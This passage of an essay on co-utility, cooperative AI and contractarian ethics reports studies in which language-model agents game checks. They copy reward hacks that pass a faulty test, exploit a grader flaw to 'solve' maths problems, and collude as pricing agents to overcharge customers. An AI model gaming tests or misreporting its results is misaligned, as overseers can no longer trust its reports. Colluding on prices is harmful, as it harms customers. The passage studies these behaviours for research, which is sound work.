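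Language models are hard to use in this way. Their owners often keep the code and parameters secret, and even someone with access to the parameters usually cannot prove what a model will do. An agent would also need to know that the program it had inspected was the one making the decision.

A weaker substitute is to tell agents how similar they are, since an agent that expects a similar agent to choose as it does has a reason to cooperate. Tewolde reports that current models generally cooperate more when they receive a higher similarity score. But they cooperate about as much when the score comes from an arbitrary random source as when it comes from a meaningful comparison, and they tend to overestimate their similarity to others. Someone could therefore exploit them by reporting a high score.

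### How cheating spreads when a check accepts it

All of these mechanisms depend on rewarding the right conduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when an automated check rewards the wrong conduct. Reward hacking means passing such a check by exploiting a flaw in it. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave language models programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified.

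In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even without a teammate's example, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when they had an empty record and learned only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

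Incentive theory would predict much of this. A penalty deters cheating only if it falls mainly on cheats. But in Vaid's experiments, honest code always got the bad mark and successful cheats got the good one, so cheating was the best response for an agent that valued acceptance.

Many agents also copied rejected cheats, although rejection should have removed the incentive. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats in the record (34%) went on to cheat. In another, agents saw a note in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat "was penalized". The note lowered the share of agents who cheated from 96% to 68%. These agents saw another agent's penalty and faced no stated loss themselves, so the result does not show that penalties fail against agents who care about them. But a designer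 cannot assume that a visible punishment will deter every agent who sees it.

Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. They may also learn the method from the record, which contains working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. The second explanation would account for the copying of rejected cheats. It matters for reputation systems because a full record of conduct teaches others how a cheat worked as well as warning them about it, while a public score can give the warning alone. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

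Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled "accepted". The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. The cheating did not carry over to the next task, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment within single conversations, 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with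 only the first agent's notes.

Most of the evidence comes from GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used for about 16,000 of the agents. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. Other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An incentive that changes how nearly every copy of one model behaves may therefore have no effect on another model.

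In a Google DeepMind experiment, cheating spread among AI agents although the researchers had not planted it. The 100 agents were working together on 71 mathematical problems and had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. According to the account quoted by Import AI (2026), the method spread through the shared library that the agents used to build on each other's proofs, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter blew the whistle.

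### Whether language models maximise payoffs

Co-utility theory assumes that agents know what they want and choose accordingly. CoopEval's models seem to fit this assumption, since they defected when defecting earned more points and most often justified their choices by their own payoffs. But the researchers had told them to maximise points, and models can behave very differently without such an instruction.

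In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. They keep whatever they have left if the pool reaches 120 units; otherwise, they lose all of it with probability p. If they split the target equally, each player contributes 20 units.

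When p is 0.9, paying this share makes sense if the others pay theirs. The group reaches its target and each player keeps 20, whereas a player who contributes nothing makes the group fail and can expect to keep only 4. When p is 0.1, a player who contributes nothing can expect to keep 36, and so can everyone else if nobody contributes. The equal split therefore meets the conditions of co-utility only at the higher risk. At the lower risk, it leaves everyone worse off than if nobody had paid.

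Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When each model played with copies of itself, four of the five contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when there was no risk, so every contribution was a pure loss. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff at a given risk, but they went on contributing about the same amount.

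The standard prompt may have encouraged this. It said that the group "must" reach the target, hinted at an equal split and never said what the player wanted. Neutral wording changed little. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the equal share at high risk. Against scripted partners whose play made every contribution a waste, every model still contributed at least some of the time.

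Success among copies of one model is therefore poor evidence that a protocol's incentives work, because agents that always contribute an equal share would succeed too. To test the incentives, a researcher has to change them and see whether behaviour changes. CoopEval meets this standard better than most studies, because its models defected without a mechanism and cooperated much more with one.

Its models also made mistakes that a rational agent would not make. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was always best but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". In a stag hunt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to settle on hunting the stag, although hunting it together is strictly co-utile and gives both players their highest payoff.

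Even if individual models do not maximise their payoffs, selection could make the population behave as if they did, since people may keep the agents that earn the most. But which agents selection favours depends on whom they compete with. If five players in the disaster game pay 20 each and the sixth pays nothing, the group misses its target. When p is 0.9, the sixth player can then expect to keep 4 and the others only 2. The free-rider does best in the group, although members of a successful group would have kept 20 each. In calculations based on the models' actual payoffs, Huynh and colleagues found that selection within a single group of six favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, it favoured a model that paid exactly the equal share when the risk was moderate or high.

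The people who deploy agents may fit the rational model better than the agents do. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of an agent as a game between its users. In their example, two firms choose bargaining agents. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second firm can add a tool that improves its bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both firms use cheap models and the second adds the tool, giving each a payoff of 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, their payoffs would be 3.91 and 4.23, but each firm would gain if it alone changed its choice. This social dilemma is between the firms, so even perfectly cooperative agents would not remove it.

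Madmon and Tennenholtz propose mediators for this stage too. A platform could ban the tool. Both firms would still choose cheap models, but they would get 4.62 and 3.85. The total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm's payoff would fall from 3.90 to 3.85. If it could keep its 3.90 by staying off the platform, it would have no reason to join, and the ban would fail the participation condition of co-utility. To give it a reason to join, the first firm would have to transfer more than 0.05 of its gain to the second.

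## Whether mutual advantage can ground ethical behaviour

Rules that make cooperation profitable can change what agents do without changing what they care about. Basing ethics on co-utility could therefore mean claiming that co-utile protocols make agents behave helpfully, that mutual advantage justifies moral rules, or that agents who follow such protocols are ethical. Experiments can show that agents behave helpfully but not that their behaviour is right, because agents can also gain by helping each other harm someone else.

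On the project's grant page, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues focus mainly on behaviour. They expected co-utile protocols to let an information society operate in a "smooth, harmonious, and even humanitarian way", and in the project's title they promised to reconcile individual freedom with the common good. Their approach makes most sense where goodwill is scarce. Someone who needs a stranger's help on the internet usually cannot tell whether the stranger is kind, but can often work out what the stranger stands to gain. Still, "humanitarian" and "common good" suggest more than agents helping each other because they gain by it. Contractarian philosophers, who base morality on agreements that serve everyone's interests, have tried to explain why mutual advantage should matter morally.

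### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argues that keeping agreements is rational even for people who care only about their own survival and contentment. His opponent is the "Foole", who admits that breaking an agreement is unjust but sees no reason to keep one when breaking it would benefit him.

Hobbes restricts the dispute to cases where the other side has already done its part or some power can compel performance. He considers a promise void when nobody can enforce it and people have reason to fear that others will default. The Templeton project began with strangers who have no common enforcer, so Hobbes would consider many of their promises void.

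Hobbes's reply to the Foole does not depend entirely on enforcement. He argues that whether a choice is reasonable depends on what the chooser could foresee, so a lucky escape does not prove that cheating was wise. He adds that nobody can survive alone in a dangerous world, and that people will not knowingly accept an ally who thinks it reasonable to deceive them. A cheat can therefore remain in society only through other people's mistakes, which he cannot count on.

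This is an argument about reputation. If cheating gains g, and others discover it with probability d and then withdraw cooperation worth L, cheating is a bad bet when

dL > g.

For Hobbes, the loss L is one's life, so even a small risk of discovery makes cheating unwise. If the loss of one's allies is a thousand times as great as the gain from a fraud, cheating is unwise whenever the chance of discovery is above one in a thousand. A peer who can return to a network under a new name has much less to lose.

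The reply also works best against a Foole who speaks openly. In it, Hobbes describes a cheat who "declareth" that cheating is reasonable, but he introduces the Foole as someone who thinks this in his heart and only sometimes says it aloud. The argument does not necessarily apply to a silent Foole who cheats only when discovery is very unlikely.

Hobbes did not believe that self-interested compliance makes a person just. In his view, just actions make someone "guiltless", whereas a just person takes care that all their actions are just. People who behave well out of fear remain unrighteous, because their will follows "the apparent benefit" of the action and not its justice. By this standard, a co-utile protocol can make agents guiltless but not just.

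### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted an answer that also covered the silent Foole. His *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends morality as a rational and impartial constraint on self-interest. This is puzzling if rationality means maximising utility, since a constraint can only reduce what an agent gets. Gauthier's solution is to judge whether dispositions are rational, as well as single actions.

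A straightforward maximiser always takes the action that brings the greatest personal benefit. A constrained maximiser keeps to a fair, mutually beneficial arrangement with people who seem likely to do the same, even if cheating would bring a greater personal benefit. With everyone else, the constrained maximiser acts like a straightforward one.

Whether constraint pays depends on how well people can read each other. In the cap game, let x be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and swap caps. Let q be the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one into giving a cap for nothing. In all other meetings, both people keep their caps and get 1. The average payoffs are then:

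- constrained maximiser: 1 + xp − (1 − x)q
- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2xq

Constraint pays better when

p/q > 1 + 1/x.

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, constrained maximisers do better if they make up more than a third of the population. If they make up half, they average 1.3 and the others 1.2. Constraint brings no advantage among very good liars or where few people are trustworthy.

Co-utility and Gauthier's theory both solve the problem of getting self-interested agents to cooperate. Designers of co-utile protocols change the situation until straightforward maximisers cooperate. Gauthier instead replaces straightforward maximisers with constrained maximisers, who swap caps in the original game even though swapping is not co-utile there.

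The approaches agree if everyone can read dispositions perfectly. Choosing a disposition is then a game in which two constrained maximisers get 2 each and any other pair gets 1 each. The rule "both be constrained" is strictly co-utile in that game. Programs that read each other's code before choosing a move come close to reading dispositions perfectly.

Critics object that a disposition can be rational to acquire but not to act on. Suppose a millionaire pays people a fortune to become disposed to burn a banknote whenever it rains. Accepting the offer makes sense, but once they have the money, burning a banknote when it rains still seems foolish. Bill may similarly benefit from being known as someone who honours a swap, but after receiving Rose's cap he would do better to keep his own as well. Gauthier answers that an action is rational if it comes from a rational disposition. This is easier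 to accept for software, whose developer can fix its disposition in advance, than for a person, who can reconsider.

Another difficulty is that Gauthier's moral principles are those that people would agree to in a hypothetical bargain. Nobody has actually promised to keep this bargain, so a purely self-interested person needs a further reason to honour it.

### The market as a morally free zone

Gauthier also thought that self-interest needs no restraint in a perfectly competitive market. In *Morals by Agreement* he calls this market a "morally free zone", a view he had argued for in *No Need for Morality* (1982). In such a market, Adam Smith's invisible hand leads people to benefit each other while pursuing their own gain. Gauthier compares morality to a "Visible Foot" that kicks people towards mutual benefit when self-interest would lead them elsewhere.

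A perfectly competitive market has strict requirements. People own their abilities and goods, and no two people can consume the same item. They are indifferent to the interests of those they trade with. No single person can affect prices, and no exchange affects anyone who has not agreed to it. Under these conditions, the market's equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. Gauthier argues that moral constraints are needed only when individual gain conflicts with mutual benefit, so the market's outcomes are neither right nor wrong.

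Co-utile protocols pass this test by definition, since they are self-enforcing and Pareto-optimal. But Gauthier also relies on features of a perfect market that the definition does not guarantee. In such a market, nobody can dictate terms and everyone gets back as much as they contribute. He notes that a person might freely choose slavery over life alone on a desert island but would still get back less than they contributed.

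Suppose the islander can gather food worth 2 alone, but produces 10 when working for a master, who gives back 3. The master knows that the islander will leave if the share gets any smaller. This arrangement can be co-utile even though the islander gets less than a third of what they produce, because both are better off than apart and neither can gain unless the other loses.

The market is also fair only if people start with fair holdings, as Gauthier acknowledges. Co-utility takes the starting point as given, so an agent that can make staying out worse for others can get them to accept worse terms. In his later book, Gauthier tries to prevent this with a rule that before bargaining, people may not improve their own position by worsening someone else's, but the definition of co-utility doesn't include one.

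His last requirement concerns outsiders. He distinguishes free-riders, who benefit without paying, from parasites, who push their costs onto others. A shipowner who steers by a lighthouse that others paid for is a free-rider, and a factory owner whose smoke harms the neighbours is a parasite. A perfect market has neither. A co-utile protocol can allow parasites, because the definition of co-utility counts only the participants' payoffs.

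A co-utile interaction is therefore a morally free zone only if its participants start from a fair position, divide the gains fairly and harm nobody outside it. Even then, it may need safeguards. Gauthier contrasts political anarchists, who imagine a society without external constraints, with moral anarchists, who imagine one without conscience. Incentive-based co-utility could do without conscience, but only by replacing it with external pressure from scores and penalties.

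### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him without being overcharged, but who does so because honesty is good for business. Kant thought that the shopkeeper does what duty requires but that his action has no moral worth, because duty is not his reason for it. The same would be true of an agent that follows a co-utile protocol purely for its own benefit.

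One reply to Kant is that the child pays a fair price whether the shopkeeper acts from duty or self-interest. Likewise, a designer who only wants peers to forward messages may not care why they do it. Kant's objection still counts against calling the peers ethical, though not against the designer's aim.

Motives also matter in practice because they affect what agents do when circumstances change. Suppose a shopkeeper gains €1 by overcharging a customer but would lose €50 in business if he were discovered. Honesty pays if the chance of discovery is above 2%. A child's parents may check the receipt, but a tourist leaving town probably won't. A shopkeeper who is honest only out of self-interest will therefore cheat the tourist but not the child, while one who values honesty will cheat neither. Nobody can tell the two shopkeepers apart by watching them serve children. For the same reason, an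 agent's good behaviour under a well-designed protocol is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In CoopEval, for example, recent models almost always defected when there was no mechanism to support cooperation.

Gauthier's constrained maximiser is more reliable than the prudent shopkeeper and would deal honestly with a trustworthy tourist even when cheating was safe. Gauthier agrees with Kant that moral constraints must apply whatever a person values, though unlike Kant he exempts the perfect market from them. But the constrained maximiser's ultimate reason for being honest is still their own advantage. Most people think robbing someone is wrong because of what it does to the victim, not because the robber loses future partners.

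A motive can differ from the advantage that produced it, however. In theoretical work on evolution, Alger and Weibull (2016) found that natural selection favours preferences that combine self-interest with a Kantian concern for what would happen if others acted the same way. They describe the environments in their models as "starkly simplified". Let κ be the weight that Bill gives to this concern. If Rose gives him her cap, giving his own is worth 2 to him. Keeping it is worth

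3(1 − κ) + 1·κ = 3 − 2κ,

because he would get 3 in fact but only 1 if both of them kept their caps. When κ is above one half, he gives, with no need for a penalty or a reputation. Selection for advantage can thus produce agents who do not act purely for their own advantage.

### People with nothing to offer

If moral rules exist because they benefit everyone who accepts them, they may not protect those who cannot return favours, such as animals, future generations and some people with severe disabilities. Hobbes's argument for equality has this problem. He tells people to acknowledge each other as equals, and adds that even if nature had made them unequal, they would make peace only on equal terms. On this argument, the strong have a reason to respect someone only if that person's refusal to make peace would leave them worse off.

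Isufi, Poje and colleagues (2022) argue in *Prismal view of ethics* that the main purpose of ethics is to help a group perform well. They observe that societies from slave-owning Greece to modern republics have required people to respect and cooperate with their equals, but have disagreed about who counts as an equal. A group can therefore perform well by its own standards while mistreating everyone it doesn't count as an equal.

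The second condition of co-utility, that each agent must do better by taking part, applies only to participants, so it does not protect anyone else. If a network gains nothing by admitting someone, leaving them out does not make its protocol any less co-utile. And if a strong agent can take what it wants by force without losing anything, no protocol that requires it to give something in return will be self-enforcing.

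Mutual insurance can give selfish people a reason to support those who cannot contribute. Suppose a hundred people each have a 5% chance of becoming unable to contribute. If the 95 who stay able each pay 1, the other five can receive 19 each. If help is worth twice as much to someone who needs it, joining on average costs each person 0.95 and brings a benefit worth 1.9. Selfish people would therefore join before learning whether they will need help. But those who already knew they would stay healthy would refuse, and the group would have no selfish reason to admit someone who had been disabled since birth.

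The philosopher John Rawls avoided this problem by imagining that people choose principles without knowing who they will be. That protects the weak, but a purely self-interested person who knows their own position has no reason to accept those principles.

Another answer is that people care about one another. If Alice loves a brother who can contribute nothing, his welfare is part of her utility, and she may reject a protocol that harms him. This protects him only as long as someone with bargaining power loves him. Some contractarians therefore regard agreements as one part of morality and base duties to the helpless on something else. Gauthier cannot easily do this, because he wants to derive morality from self-interest alone.

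### Whether incentives weaken moral motives

According to Isufi and colleagues, the economist Samuel Bowles argued in 2016 that incentives and social preferences are not separable, because incentives affect the preferences. This challenges designers' usual assumption that an incentive adds to whatever moral motives people already have. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that when day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for collecting their children late, about twice as many came late. One explanation is that parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting now thought they were paying for the extra time.

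In the cap game, suppose Bill's conscience makes giving worth an extra 1.2 to him. He gives, because keeping his cap would gain him only 1. A designer then introduces a penalty of 0.3 for keeping. Suppose Bill now sees the exchange as a transaction, and the weight of his conscience falls by half to 0.6. Conscience and penalty together come to only 0.9, so he keeps his cap. A weak incentive can therefore lead to less giving than no incentive, and here the penalty would have to exceed 0.4 for Bill to give.

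The same thing may happen on a larger scale. According to *The pursuit of happiness* (2025), the moral foundations of Smith's invisible hand seem to be "crowded out" when impersonal markets expand. If so, making every interaction co-utile might weaken the goodwill a society would need wherever the incentives failed.

It is unclear whether this applies to AI agents. Parents may see a fine for lateness as paying for a service, and a language model could interpret a reward in the same way. Huynh and colleagues found that a prompt that stresses money can make models less generous, but the effect need not last, because a new conversation starts with the same model parameters. Training changes those parameters, so a developer who rewarded cooperation only when it was profitable might produce an agent that had learned to look for the profit.

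Researchers could test whether a reward weakens an agent's motive to cooperate by measuring how often it cooperates without a reward, adding a small one and then taking it away. If the agent then cooperated less often than it did at first, the reward would have weakened the motive.

### A cartel as a co-utile protocol

Cooperation can harm outsiders even when the participants' motives for helping each other stay strong. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give the example of reputation systems on illegal online markets, which help criminals cooperate. They also warn that cooperation can become collusion, in which firms stop competing with each other and their customers lose out.

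A small market shows how collusion can be co-utile. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a model in which a seller's sales fall with its own price and rise with its rival's. Suppose two sellers each make their product for €1 a unit, and each sells this many units a day:

13 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price).

If they compete, both charge €5. If they want the highest joint profit, both charge €7. Their daily profits in euros are:

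| | Seller B charges €7 | Seller B charges €5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller A charges €7** | 36, 36 | 24, 40 |
| **Seller A charges €5** | 40, 24 | 32, 32 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither seller would keep to €7 if they met only once. In a repeated market, they can agree to charge €7 until someone cuts the price, and €5 from then on. As on the shared router, the agreement holds if the probability δ that another day follows is at least one half. If a seller who cheats can choose any price, the most profitable is €5.50, and δ must then be at least 0.53.

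For more patient sellers, the cartel meets all three conditions of co-utility. Neither seller gains by leaving, since each earns €36 a day instead of €32, and no other pair of prices would make one better off without hurting the other. But their customers lose €28 a day: €24 from paying €2 more on each of the 12 units they still buy, and €4 of benefit from the four units they no longer buy. The sellers gain only €8 between them, so the cartel causes a net loss of €20 a day.

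### Evidence from pricing agents

Language models can arrive at collusive prices without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds and could communicate only through those prices. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and under one prompt their total profits came close to a monopolist's.

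To investigate why, Fish and colleagues restarted some simulations from an earlier point and replaced an agent's written plans with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then set significantly higher prices, which suggests that fear of retaliation helped keep prices high, as it does in the cartel above.

Garra repeated the main experiment with the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1 and got weaker results. Under the prompt that had produced the highest prices, 76% of runs ended with prices above the competitive level, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly level. Under a prompt that mentioned undercutting rivals, 29% ended above the competitive level, so a small change in wording can affect whether customers pay too much.

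Keppo and colleagues tested how collusion depends on the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
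| Two patient agents of different model sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results roughly fit the theory of repeated games. A short-sighted seller has little to fear from future punishment, and a seller who cannot see its rival's prices cannot easily tell who cheated. But in the cartel above, a seller with δ below one half would always cut its price and end the collusion, whereas prices in the experiment stayed 10% too high even with one short-sighted agent. The high prices among three sellers also show that adding a competitor does not always help customers.

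Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a more competitive market, where goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most standard learning algorithms ended up near the competitive price. Language-model agents that chose a new price every round, after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices, could keep prices high when they played copies of themselves. Agents that based their choices on summaries of past rounds, and only occasionally updated a range of possible prices, moved towards the competitive price.

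Inspecting an agent's model and prompt is therefore not enough to predict whether it will raise prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Simple learning algorithms can be a danger too, since one of them, UCB, kept prices close to the maximum when it played itself.

Collusion can take other forms too. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which profit-seeking language-model firms divided up product markets without communicating. It also mentions work on online platforms and sellers that independently learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. Customers can lose in this way without any agreement among sellers.

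### Counting everyone who is affected

An obvious repair is to count everyone a protocol affects as a participant, but the cartel may still be co-utile with its customers included. Customers who buy at €7 prefer buying to going without, so they gain by taking part. Cutting the price to €5 would help them but hurt the sellers, so the higher price is still Pareto-optimal if no other changes are possible.

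The result changes if customers can pay the sellers to stop. The cartel costs customers €28 a day and gains the sellers €8. Customers could therefore offer the sellers €10 a day in return for a price of €5, and everyone would be better off. The cartel would then fail the Pareto condition. But the payment would reward the sellers for overcharging. Gauthier says the polluting factory owner would remain a parasite even if the neighbours bought him out, because they would still be paying his costs.

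If the cartel is compared with a competitive market instead of with buying nothing, customers are €28 worse off and the participation condition fails. This gives the right answer, but only because of a prior judgement that customers are entitled to competitive prices, which co-utility does not supply.

A rule that everyone affected must gain would forbid too much. A new shop with lower prices harms its rivals, and a price cut that breaks up a cartel harms the other members. The rule would therefore have to distinguish harms that people may complain about from those they must accept, which is a moral question. It would also have to account for people who cannot take part, such as future generations who will live with today's pollution.

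A more practical repair is to charge the participants for the harm they do. Suppose the two sellers expect to repay customers a fraction M of every overcharge, allowing for the chance that they aren't caught. At €7, each seller overcharges by €12 a day and gains €4 from the cartel, so the cartel is unprofitable if M is above one third. Smaller overcharges lose fewer sales, so M must be at least one half to deter them all. If a court caught one overcharge in six, it could achieve this by awarding triple damages. A fixed fine works less well because it doesn't depend on the cartel's price, so a cartel that is still profitable after the fine has no reason to lower its price.

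Garra tested this approach on the DeepSeek agents. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not stop the agents from overcharging. Expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level under the prompt that had produced the highest prices. Adding a third seller that set prices at random lowered them further. The evidence comes from one model, but suggests that changing the payoffs works better than appealing to the agents. However, damages require someone outside the market to detect overcharging and collect the money, the kind of authority that co-utility researchers hoped to do without.

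Wider cooperation might also help. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that large, widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to be beneficial, because cooperation directly benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. In the cartel, however, the harm to outsiders is more than three times the members' gain. The suggestion is more plausible if customers also become better at cooperating, for example by buying as a group from whichever seller charges less.

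### Incentives or cooperative values for AI agents

Designers might rely on incentives alone because they can inspect a protocol's rules more easily than an agent's values. On an open network, an agent may belong to a stranger who could have trained it to do anything. A good protocol can work with such an agent as long as it responds to rewards, and the selection results in CoopEval suggest that good mechanisms can also favour cooperative agents over time. But incentives reward only behaviour that someone can observe. They don't stop malicious peers who value damage more than reputation, and Vaid's agents cheated when a faulty test rewarded cheating.

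The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues in *AI and Society* (2023) that the prisoner's dilemma gives a bad result because its payoffs leave out trust. Repeating the game can restore cooperation, but he considers this solution "fragile" and dependent on implausible assumptions about what agents can remember and infer. He would instead include in each agent's own utility a reward for being trustworthy and a penalty for being untrustworthy.

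In Kuipers's version of the game, the most an agent can gain by defecting is 2, so cooperation becomes dominant if the added reward and penalty total more than 2. This works like a reputation penalty, except that it would also apply when nobody is observing the agent. He admits that the method also depends on choosing the right values.

Seng Loke, who studies networks of autonomous devices, draws on Kant to reach a similar position in *Designed to Cooperate* (2021). Loke proposes that machines sharing public space should try to cooperate first and consider alternatives only if problems arise. Each machine would choose the strategy it would prefer all of them to follow. Delivery robots from rival companies, for example, would travel single file along a narrow pavement to leave room for pedestrians, even if this slowed them down. Cities could certify robots as cooperative before allowing them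 onto the streets.

Loke acknowledges that tests could not cover every situation and that others might exploit a cooperative machine. He also notes that ethical cooperation may disadvantage the individual, so it is not always the same as rational cooperation.

Cooperative values that extend only to other agents can worsen harm to outsiders. Sellers who ask what price they would want both to charge will answer €7. A seller with the half-Kantian preferences that Alger and Weibull describe has no reason to undercut a rival charging €7 once κ reaches one half, even if the two meet only once. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, note that people generally want pricing agents to compete. Kuipers likewise warns that trust and cooperation within a society do not guarantee that it treats others well.

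The values' most important feature is whose interests they include. The cartel earns each seller an extra €4 a day and costs customers €28. A seller that cared nothing for its rival would still prefer competition if it gave customers' losses more than one seventh of the weight it gave its own profit.

Agents that almost entirely share people's goals may still produce bad outcomes unless the rules give them suitable incentives. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service, which is only as good as the weaker agent's work. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. Both care about the overall quality, but an agent also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, or 2 if they choose the same. This is a version of the traveller's dilemma, so the only equilibrium is again the lowest choice. Both choose 0 and get 2 each, although they would get 9 each if both chose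 7. With a longer scale of qualities, the same bonus becomes tiny compared with what is at stake, but both agents still choose 0.

These arguments favour using both. In the cap game with a reputation penalty r, let d and e again be the probabilities that a keeper and a giver get a bad mark. If an agent's own values make giving worth an extra m, giving is dominant when

m + (d − e)r > 1.

With d = 0.3 and e = 0.05, incentives alone require a penalty above 4. If m is 0.6, a penalty above 1.6 is enough, so honest agents lose less when the system penalises them by mistake. Values help most where cheating is hard to detect, and penalties can compensate for weak values. However, the formula assumes that adding a penalty leaves m unchanged, an assumption Bowles rejects for people.
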